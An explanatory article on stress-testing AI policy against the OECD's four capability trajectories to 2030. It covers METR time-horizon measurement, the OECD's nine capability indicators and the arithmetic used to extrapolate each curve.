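# Testing AI policy against four capability trajectories: stall, slow, continue and accelerate

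## What capability scenarios are and where the four-way set came from

Testing policy against capability trajectories lets policymakers make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) without first settling how capable it will become. A capability trajectory is how the abilities of the most capable AI systems change over time. Analysts describe several possible trajectories, usually to 2030, and ask how a proposed law, safety rule or spending plan would fare under each.

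The best-known set of scenarios has four paths: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It comes from a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does economic and policy research for its member countries. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four. Their scenarios for 2030 range from AI that is about as good as it was in 2025 to AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) then included the set in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

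A range that wide would make a poor prediction, and its authors did not offer it as one.

### Forecasts, scenarios and scenario sets

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability attached. For a couple who have booked a garden for a wedding next June, one forecast would be that there is a 30% chance of rain that afternoon. If a forecaster makes many such claims, others can score them by checking whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance.

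A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to examine decisions. For example, a couple planning an outdoor party might imagine that rain sets in at noon, the lawn turns to mud, the caterers' van can't get up the track, and eighty guests crowd into the kitchen. The scenario has no probability attached, but the couple still learn from it that the food and the guests both depend on the same dry ground.

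A scenario set is several contrasting scenarios meant to be used together, such as the wet afternoon, a heatwave, a gale and a mild dry day. Checking the plan against every one of them is called a stress test, though some practitioners call it wind-tunnelling. The couple might find that a marquee helps in the rain and the heat but is a hazard in the gale. They can do this the previous autumn, when nobody can usefully forecast the weather for the day. Deciding how much to spend on the marquee is harder, and they would probably want to know the odds of each kind of weather first.

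Scenarios are harder to judge than forecasts because a single outcome rarely refutes them. If a couple plans for rain at their wedding, a dry day does not show that the rain scenario was a mistake. A scenario can still be incoherent, implausible or unhelpful, but its author runs less risk of being proved wrong than a forecaster does.

### Frontier AI, training compute and scaling

The four trajectories concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A system at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026, so a rule that applies to "frontier AI" covers different systems each year.

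These systems are neural networks, which store what they learn in a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, developers run data through the network, and a procedure adjusts the parameters little by little to make the network better at some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. Running the finished model takes further calculation, called inference compute. Since 2024, developers have deliberately let models use more inference compute to work through a problem in steps before they answer.

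Scaling means enlarging the model, the data and the compute. Hobbs and colleagues recount that researchers found models improve predictably as these inputs grow, and called these relationships scaling laws. Since 2010, the number of parameters in frontier models has risen 2.4-fold a year, the training data 2.6-fold, and the training compute more than fourfold. Bengio and colleagues put the recent growth of compute in the largest models at about fivefold a year, which would multiply it roughly 3,000-fold by 2030 if it lasted. Developers have also made training more efficient, halving the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

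Scaling laws are patterns in past data, and they are not guaranteed to hold at scales nobody has tried. They also predict technical measures of performance, not usefulness. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the laws implied. People will lean towards the faster trajectories if they expect the laws to hold and the improvements to keep being useful, and towards the slower ones if they doubt either.

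### The time horizon

Compute measures what goes into an AI system. To measure what the system can do, writers of capability scenarios rely heavily on the time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

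METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR calculates the human time as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts.

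METR then connects each model to software that lets it use tools and act step by step, runs it six times on every task, and checks for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, using the known human completion time for each task. This S-shaped curve gives the probability of success, *p*(*t*), on a task that takes a human time *t*. The probability is high for short tasks and falls as *t* grows. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p*(*t*) = 0.5, and the 80% time horizon is the *t* at which *p*(*t*) = 0.8.

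OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure is how long the tasks take a human, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate applies across tasks rather than to each one. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who would be slower than an employee who knows it well.

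A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs that matter. In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, the best systems had a time horizon in software development of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 25 minutes at 80%.

The measure became famous for its trend. METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which makes it tempting to extrapolate.

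Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made an actual forecast in January 2026. Her median guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The leading model's horizon was about five hours when she made them, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12. Because she had given numbers, she and others could check the forecast and see that it was too cautious.

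The 12-hour figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR had few left to set an upper limit, and METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. METR also estimated most of the human completion times for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

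Uncertainty in the human times affects estimates of individual models' horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A trajectory's slope is therefore better known than its starting point. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could affect the slope as well.

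The kind of task also matters. METR built its collection from self-contained problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most office work is not like that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so the figures do not convert into one another, but a success rate near 50% on tasks of two to four hours is well below what the benchmark horizons of 2026 would suggest.

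METR has begun to test for the difference. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

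### From scenario planning to the OECD set

Scenario planning is much older than the present interest in AI. Herman Kahn and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used scenarios to think about nuclear war in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method well known in business in the 1970s. Governments adopted it as part of what they call strategic foresight.

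Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) applied it to frontier AI in 2023, ahead of that November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) consists of five stories about the world in 2030, from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". Capability was one of five factors that the team varied. They left new government policies out of the stories so that officials could try their own ideas against each. They described the scenarios as "not predictions", and conceded that they had worked fast and that parts might soon look dated.

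Two years later the OECD team turned to the narrower question of how capable AI itself might be by 2030. Hamish Hobbs, of the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, drafted the paper with colleagues from that unit and from the division that works on AI. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine technical experts, put draft scenarios to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, and extended existing trends, including METR's, to give each scenario some numbers. The OECD published the paper in February 2026. Its analysis of AI capabilities uses information available up to October 2025, so it doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.6 or anything released later.

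Governments need to prepare for AI progress that nobody can predict with certainty, and Hobbs and colleagues intend the scenarios to give them a common range of plausible trajectories to start from. They call these futures "plausible but uncertain" and decline to assign probabilities to them. They also do not claim to have covered every possibility; progress might, for example, be fast until 2027 and then stop.

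The OECD published the paper as a working paper, a format it uses for preliminary results and research in progress. It asks readers not to report the paper as the official view of the organisation or its member countries. The paper's scenarios are also not predictions.

Most policymakers probably know the four scenarios through the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for the series, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues present a condensed version of the scenarios, each with a sketch of 2030, a possible route to it and a historical parallel. They leave out the scores on the OECD's nine scales of AI ability and the variants that Hobbs and colleagues attached to each scenario. They do not rank the four by likelihood, and they note that there is little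 agreement among experts on which is most likely.

The OECD describes its paper as a contribution to the Report's safety assessment, and the two groups worked closely together. Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the Report's writing team for their input. Of the nine experts they interviewed, Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and six others are among its senior advisers. When the Report adopted the four trajectories, they gained a far larger audience and many more reviewers, but the Report's team had not arrived at the same four independently.

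## The four trajectories and how to tell them apart

The OECD's four scenarios are named for what happens to the pace of improvement in frontier AI after 2025. For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues describe what the most capable systems can do in 2030 and how much human direction those systems need. They also give a way the world might get there, a past technology that followed a similar course, and reasons for and against finding the scenario plausible.

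### Progress stalls

In the stall trajectory, progress at the frontier largely halts soon after 2025, and the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Developers have made them easier to use and built them into more products. They quickly do a range of tasks that would take a person hours, including some university-level mathematics, but they still invent facts (hallucinate) and lose track of longer or more complex work. Their memory is limited to notes and snapshots. People have to write detailed prompts, supply the background and check the results. Robots manage only simple tasks in tightly controlled settings, or harder ones after a lot of training for the specific job.

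AI progress could stall if existing methods hit fundamental limits and nobody finds an innovation to match the transformer, the 2017 network design that made modern language models possible. Larger models and more training in step-by-step reasoning might stop producing gains, or developers might run out of compute and data. Public caution, government policy or a collapse in investment could also stall progress.

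The historical parallel is the speed of airliners, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so ordinary airliners were limited more by cost than by what was possible. The parallel is loose because Hobbs and colleagues define their scenarios by the most capable systems, so a comparable advance in AI would end the stall, however expensive the system was.

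They support this scenario by citing signs that making models larger had begun to improve them less than developers hoped. Gains from reasoning training might also fail to extend beyond mathematics and coding. Developers were increasing the compute for such training about tenfold a year, which they could sustain only until about 2026, when it would approach all the training compute available. But developers will probably find some new methods in five years, and scaling would bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. These objections count against a strict plateau but are compatible with a slowdown.

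### Progress slows

Systems in 2030 are much better than those of 2025, but progress has slowed. They answer expert-level questions on any topic, usually reliably, and reason like researchers on well-structured problems in mathematics and science. They can work alone on tasks that would take a person hours or days, for example by using a computer, searching the web or dealing with a service on someone's behalf. People still have to define the tasks clearly, give detailed guidance and review important decisions. The systems remain poor at learning new skills after release, though developers can partly compensate by training them further for a particular industry. Robots are still used mostly in laboratories and warehouses.

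On this trajectory, deep learning, the technique behind today's neural networks, reaches maturity. Researchers have already made the easiest improvements, investors see lower returns and spend less, and shortages of energy or data may limit progress. Antibiotic discovery slowed in a similar way. Researchers found new antibiotics quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then more slowly once they had found most of those that existing methods could easily detect.

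Cost is a good reason to take this scenario seriously. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and few investors can keep paying for that growth unless the returns are large. The spread of AI-written text on the web may also degrade the training data for future models.

Hobbs and colleagues cite the steady past rate of algorithmic improvement and the money already committed as evidence against it. Analysts projected that the five highest-spending American companies would spend $736 billion on capital investments in 2025 and 2026, though some of that money pays for serving customers rather than developing better models.

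### Progress continues

In this scenario, progress from 2025 to 2030 is as remarkable as progress from 2020 to 2025, which began with GPT-3 and included the first years of ChatGPT. Systems in 2030 complete many entirely digital professional jobs that would take a person about a month, such as a software engineering project. People set the general direction and bounds, but the systems often work with high autonomy within them, including when dealing with a range of other people and organisations. The systems learn on the job to some extent, using databases of key facts, frequent automated retraining and very large context windows (the amount of material a model can consider at once). Robots handle some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses.

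AI follows the "continue" trajectory if scaling and reasoning training keep producing gains, or if new algorithms produce them once those methods stop working. This would resemble Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades.

There seems to be room for the necessary growth. One estimate that Hobbs and colleagues use suggests that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. The training run might draw 6 gigawatts of power, compared with about 20 for all US data centres at the time of the estimate. The case against rests on the weaknesses of 2025 systems in areas such as continual learning, creativity and noticing their own mistakes, which both more compute and new methods might fail to fix.

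### Progress accelerates

By 2030 AI systems match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities. They can do almost any professional task in a digital environment, however long or complex, and they keep learning as they work. They pursue broad strategic goals, revise them when circumstances change, and collaborate with people where necessary. Robots do complex work in many industries but still largely lag behind humans, except in roles developers built them for.

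Faster progress comes from a combination of continued scaling, new breakthroughs and AI's growing contribution to its own development. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020, when new methods made costs fall faster than exponentially.

The evidence on AI's contribution to its own development has been mixed. AI systems have already found better algorithms for running data centres, designing chips and training models. In one set of randomised trials, coding assistants helped developers complete tasks 26% faster, but in another they slowed experienced developers by about 20%, though the developers believed they were working faster. Those trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's figures on its agents' success at research tasks are more recent, but they do not measure time saved.

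Another objection has held up better. Even if AI speeds up programming and research, the supply of energy and compute for experiments could still limit progress. So could a shortage of new ideas, if they become harder to find as researchers use up the accessible ones.

The need for human direction falls steadily across the four trajectories, from detailed prompting in the stall to broad goals in the acceleration. But the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed pointed out that human involvement is partly a design choice, which makes it an unreliable sign of the trajectory we are on. A hospital might insist that a doctor approve every decision by a system that hardly needs supervision, and a careless firm might leave a weak system to run on its own.

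### Level and rate of change

The four trajectories are named for how fast AI capabilities change, rather than for what AI systems can do at a given date. "Progress continues" means that capabilities keep growing rapidly. In the stall, AI stays about as good as it is now, while in the slowdown it still gets better every year.

Rates are also easy to misjudge because they depend on the measure used. A quantity that doubles each year goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, so it gains 1, then 2, then 4. Its progress is accelerating if measured by yearly gains but steady if measured by doublings. Hobbs and colleagues use Moore's law as their parallel for continued progress, which shows that they count doublings. In their terms, progress accelerates only if the doublings come faster, as they did in DNA sequencing, and slows if each doubling takes longer than the last.

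Their other two parallels are less consistent. Airliner speed is a level that stopped rising. The number of antibiotics discovered each year is a rate, and the stock of known antibiotics kept growing while discoveries slowed.

A scenario can also start from the level of capability AI reaches. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes a Trajectory 3 in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Anyone could check that in 2030 without agreeing on how good AI was in 2025 or how fast it had improved since. But the description alone doesn't specify whether AI reached that level in 2027 or in December 2029, which would give governments very different amounts of time to adapt.

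The same publication finds that AI capabilities will continue to increase. This rules out the stall, but despite the similar wording, it doesn't favor "Progress continues" over the slowdown or the acceleration, since capabilities increase in all three.

### The nine AI Capability Indicators

To describe the levels in more detail, Hobbs and colleagues use the AI Capability Indicators, nine scales from 1 to 5 that compare AI with human abilities. The OECD released a trial version in June 2025, leaving out a draft tenth scale for consciousness. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them.

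The names language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity and vision are self-explanatory. Metacognition and critical thinking is the ability to check one's own reasoning and to know what one does not know. Knowledge, learning and memory covers how a system acquires, stores and retrieves information. Physical manipulation is the ability to handle objects, and robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in the physical world, which draws on most of the other abilities.

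Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. For manipulation, the OECD's typical tasks are moving cereal boxes from known positions in a warehouse (level 1), picking toy blocks off a table (2), setting a table for a meal (3), unloading a dishwasher (4) and helping a person to dress (5).

AI is rated at a level only if it shows most aspects of the ability consistently and reliably. The ratings are based on good tests where they exist, but depend heavily on expert judgement for abilities such as creativity and social interaction.

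The table gives the scores that Hobbs and colleagues assign to the most capable systems in 2030. They call the scores hypothetical. The stall scores match the OECD's ratings for late 2024, which were more than a year old when the paper appeared.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
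| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Seven of the nine scales distinguish the slowdown from continued progress. Language and social interaction have the same scores in both, so a more fluent or more tactful chatbot would not help to tell them apart. Only language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition have different scores in the stall and the slowdown. Abilities such as vision also improve in the slowdown, but by less than a full level, so their whole-number scores are the same.

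The levels are ordered stages, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. Going from 2 to 3 in manipulation may be much harder than going from 3 to 4 in language, so averaging the nine scores or adding up the gains would mean little.

AI stood at 2 or 3 on every scale in late 2024. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that this follows indirectly from how the experts built the scales, so it is not a finding. They generally used the lower levels for what AI could already do and the upper levels for what was still difficult for it.

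The experts also worked on the scales separately, so the levels don't always match from one scale to another. AI overcomes hallucination only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge, which would help to prevent hallucination, appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that later versions may need to align the scales.

Each rating goes to the best AI of any kind, so a set of scores may not describe any single system. Creativity scored 3 in late 2024 because of AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically rated 2. The manipulation score came from robotic arms in factories. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for general intelligence, but nine specialised systems could in principle earn those scores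 between them without amounting to a general intelligence.

### The eight variants

The main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at about the same rates relative to one another. That might not happen, so Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each scenario, with different scores on some of the scales.

In the first variant of the stall, AI becomes a better narrow tool. Problem solving rises from 2 to 3 because developers make progress in fields such as coding and theorem proving, but the skill does not carry over to other work. In the second, simple AI agents appear. Metacognition rises to 3, and systems can monitor their own progress well enough to do simple computer tasks without help. Developers might achieve this by improving the performance of existing language models, so products could improve noticeably even if general capability did not.

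In a slowdown, simple robots might still carry out several steps in a row despite changes in light, weather or clutter. The scores for manipulation and robotic intelligence would both rise from 2 to 3, contrary to the usual expectation that physical skills will lag. Alternatively, AI might remain socially limited, and its score for social interaction would stay at 2. It could analyse a written account of a quarrel but would struggle to take part in a live conversation among several people.

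Forgetful AI is the most instructive variant of continued progress because it shows that a single bottleneck can lower several scores. Learning and memory stay at 3 instead of reaching 4. As a result, social interaction drops from 3 to 2, since a system that cannot remember people cannot maintain relationships with them, and problem solving drops from 4 to 3. In the digital-only variant, cognitive abilities advance as expected, but vision stays at 3 and the two robotic scores stay at 2.

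The last two variants go beyond the accelerated scenario. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as capable as humans on all nine scales. In the accelerated scenario, AI already scores 5 on seven scales, so only the two physical abilities still have to reach human level. In the superintelligence variant, AI scores above 5 on those seven scales and reaches 5 on the two physical ones.

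Each of the first six variants changes one to three scores by no more than one level, so they all stay close to the main scenarios. Much more lopsided futures are possible, but even small differences in the profile can matter for policy. When the OECD compared the nine indicators with occupational requirements, it found that some occupations were most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others were more exposed to robots and machine vision. A labour ministry that prepared for the digital-only variant would have retrained the wrong people if simple robots arrived instead.

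### Three hard cases

If AI advanced at its recent pace until 2027 and then stopped improving, its path would not quite fit either the stall or the slow trajectory. By 2030, AI would have gone three years without improving, as in a stall, but it would be well beyond its 2025 level and perhaps close to where the slow trajectory would have taken it. It might have reached that level three years earlier than on the slow trajectory, giving governments less time to prepare but then a long pause in which to catch up. A policy test should treat this as a separate trajectory and specify the capability level for each year.

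A description of 2030 also doesn't cover what comes afterwards. Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected fairly slow progress until 2030 but thought AI would still reach the capabilities of the accelerated scenario in later decades. They would see a slowdown as a delay, while someone who thinks current methods are nearly exhausted might expect little further progress. The two would probably disagree about which long-term institutions are worth building.

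In the second case, the most capable systems stop improving while the use of AI spreads. This is still a stall, however dramatic the economic effects, because the scenarios are defined by the capability of those systems, not by how many people use them. Hobbs and colleagues expect adoption to continue in the stall. Falling costs would help, since a system can become affordable without improving. Between 2022 and 2024, the cost of running a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a test of language understanding fell 280-fold. Adoption needs its own axis, and so does security. A ministry that took "stall" to mean little change in employment could be badly wrong.

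The boundary is less clear when better products make old models more useful. The simple agents described above count as a stall even though they can do things that 2025 agents could not do reliably. If they also became better at problem solving and social interaction, they would be close to the slowdown scenario. Hobbs and colleagues do not specify how many points mark the change from one scenario to the next.

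The third case is a system that surpasses every human mathematician but cannot tidy a room. Such uneven abilities are plausible, since the UK government reports that AI systems already surpassed experts in certain domains in 2026. On the OECD's scales, excelling in one field is not enough for a high rating. In late 2024, the OECD's experts gave problem solving a 2 even though some planning programs were superhuman at logistics, because those programs needed someone to state the problem in precise technical terms. Higher levels require AI to handle problems described in everyday language and, eventually, to identify the problem in a messy situation for itself.

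Mathematical ability therefore does not show which trajectory the world is on. A system that is good at mathematics but little else fits the narrow-tools variant of the stall, which explicitly includes theorem provers. If its other cognitive abilities have reached 4, it fits the digital-only variant of continued progress. If they have reached 5 and robots are still at 2, it fits none of the twelve profiles, since even the main accelerated scenario has robots at 4. That gap matters because a future in which AI can do any desk job but no manual work is one of the easier ones to imagine.

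The OECD designed the indicators to cover the full range of human abilities that people use at work, so it makes sense for one exceptional skill to count for little. That choice suits security policy less well, because a government that depends on encryption should worry about superhuman mathematics whether or not the same system can do simple physical tasks.

### The ceiling of the scale

Level 5, the highest on the scale, is roughly human level, so Hobbs and colleagues can describe superintelligence only as "above 5". Some of the most serious risks begin in that range, but the scale doesn't distinguish between systems within it. A system slightly better than a good lawyer would get the same score as one that no group of humans could follow or check, though the two call for very different safeguards.

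The OECD distinguishes two ways AI can exceed human ability. AI is quantitatively superhuman if it does what people do, but faster, more accurately or with more data. It is qualitatively superhuman if it does things people cannot do. Even the bottom of the scale includes quantitatively superhuman programs, such as search engines, so speed alone does not move a system past level 5. The scales do not yet cover qualitatively superhuman abilities, but the OECD may extend them later.

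"Human level" also varies between scales, because some compare AI with average people and others with experts. On the creativity scale, level 4 corresponds to the general population and level 5 to world-class creators, with an acclaimed international bestseller as one example. But on the vision scale, level 5 is ordinary human sight.

Some of the examples also look out of place. The OECD illustrates level 4 of creativity with a wedding speech that links events in the couple's lives with humour and tact, which people already ask chatbots to write. It illustrates level 5 of metacognition with an assistant that has to find a file whose name relates to an eclipse, decide whether a match is close enough, and email it to Jason. This office errand is at the same level as the bestseller. The row of 5s in the accelerated scenario combines very different standards, and AI might meet some of them years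 before others.

One alternative is to measure tasks instead of comparing AI with people. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 scales to rate what a task demands, then describes an AI system by the demands it can meet. The scales are meant not to saturate, so they could separate systems that the OECD would group together above 5. In a trial with 15 language models and 63 tasks, the ratings predicted success on new questions better than the statistical methods used for comparison.

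The OECD's own metacognition scale began similarly, by rating how much metacognition a task demands without reference to humans or AI. But policymakers can immediately understand what it means for AI to be as good as a person, whereas a score on an open-ended difficulty scale would need explaining every time.

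## The arithmetic behind the four curves

The OECD's scenarios include nine scores and, for each scenario, estimates of the 50% time horizon in mid-2030 for software and six other kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues get these estimates by extending METR's trends, using rules explained in an annex. The rules are simple enough to check by hand, and doing so shows that some less visible choices about units, dates and past trends can matter as much as the choice of scenario.

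### Four rules and one formula

Every curve starts from the longest horizon observed in 2025 and the doubling time observed up to then. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stays constant. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. If it continues, every doubling takes the same time. If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. For software, where the doubling time is seven months, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months in the slowdown, and 7, 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months in the acceleration.

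Let *d* be the length of the first doubling in months, and *r* the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The time *T* needed for *N* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

*T* = *d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … + *dr*ᴺ⁻¹ = *d*(*r*ᴺ − 1)/(*r* − 1)

When *r* = 1, this is simply *dN*. Otherwise, solving for *N* shows that after *t* months the horizon has grown by a factor of

(1 + (*r* − 1)*t*/*d*)^(ln 2/ln *r*)

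In the slowdown, *r* is 1.3 and the exponent is about 2.6, so the horizon grows as a power of time. In the long run, waiting twice as long multiplies the horizon by about six, far less than with a fixed doubling time, where it squares the growth factor. In the acceleration, *r* is 0.9 and the exponent is about −6.6. The expression in brackets shrinks to zero after *d*/(1 − *r*) months, when the horizon becomes infinite. For software, that takes 70 months.

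In the slowdown, the doubling time lengthens by 0.3 months each month, from 7 months to about 24 by mid-2030. In the acceleration, it shortens by 0.1 months each month, falling to 1.4 months by mid-2030 and reaching zero in 2031.

An infinite horizon can make sense. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that a system able to do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon by definition, without having to be arbitrarily intelligent. If developers ever build such a system, the horizon must first grow faster than exponentially, but past data don't indicate when that might happen. METR fitted several shapes to the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential matched them much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The slow and accelerated curves both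 depart from the record up to then.

### The software case

For software, Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. They do not give a start date, but their results fit a period of about 56 months. If that period ends in mid-2030, it starts at the end of October 2025, when they stopped collecting evidence.

If progress continues, 56 months contain eight doublings, which multiply the horizon by 256, from 137 minutes to 35,072 minutes, or 585 hours. In the slowdown, the expression in brackets is 1 + 0.3 × 56/7 = 3.4, and raising it to the power 2.64 gives a factor of about 25. In the acceleration, the expression is 1 − 0.1 × 56/7 = 0.2, and raising it to the power −6.58 gives a factor of almost 40,000.

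| Trajectory | Doublings by mid-2030 | 50% horizon by the formula | Figure printed by the OECD | 80% horizon by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 4.7 | 58 hours (2.4 days) | 2 days | 11 hours |
| Continues | 8 | 585 hours (24.4 days) | 24 days | 111 hours |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | 90,600 hours (10.3 years) | More than 1 month | 17,200 hours (2 years) |

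The formula reproduces all four printed figures, allowing for rounding. Hobbs and colleagues seem to round hours down, since their stall figure for mathematics is 3 hours but the formula gives 3 hours and 58 minutes.

The last column starts from GPT-5's horizon of 26 minutes at an 80% success rate. Hobbs and colleagues chart the four curves at that rate but give only the 50% figures in the scenarios. If progress continues, AI in mid-2030 completes half of the software tasks that take a person 585 hours, but it reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

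The start date also affects the results. If the curve for continued progress had started with GPT-5's release in August 2025, it would have had almost three more months to grow and would have passed one month. Hobbs and colleagues don't give specific figures beyond that point, so they would have printed "more than 1 month" for both continued and accelerated progress.

### What counts as a month

Hobbs and colleagues set their limit at 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is a calendar month of 24-hour days. But METR's human times are hours of actual work, so METR's original paper counts a month as 167 working hours.

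By that standard, the "24 days" of continued progress are three and a half months of full-time work. A reader who assumed eight-hour working days would get 192 hours, a third of the real figure. The "2 days" of the slowdown are more than seven working days. The scenario texts are closer to METR's convention. Hobbs and colleagues write that under continued progress, AI can do many professional tasks that would take a person about a month, which is a cautious description of a 585-hour horizon.

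The choice of month also changes when AI reaches a one-month horizon:

| Trajectory | Month of 167 working hours | Calendar month of 730 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | August 2028 | March 2029 |
| Continues | June 2029 | September 2030 |
| Slows | 2033 | 2041 |
| Stalls | Never | Never |

The June 2029 date agrees with METR's central estimate of mid-2029, which METR based on earlier models. The same calculation can show how long a government has to put a safeguard in place before AI reaches a given level.

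In the slowdown, confusing the two kinds of month shifts the date of a one-month horizon by more than seven years, because the later doublings are so long. Errors of this kind are usually thought to be minor because they matter less when the doubling time is fixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At the past rate, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add only 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8.

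The annex also contains an error. Its text gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, while its table gives 137. METR reported about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so the 217 probably came from running the digits together. The scenarios use the correct number. Starting from 217 minutes, continued progress would have led to 926 hours and passed the one-month limit.

By coincidence, the wrong number is now closer to the best estimate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger and revised set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. The model had not changed. (Newer models have moved the starting point much further.)

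### The ratio and the doubling time

Hobbs and colleagues admit that the accelerated scenario's assumption that each doubling comes 10% faster than the last is "relatively arbitrary", and they try other values. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

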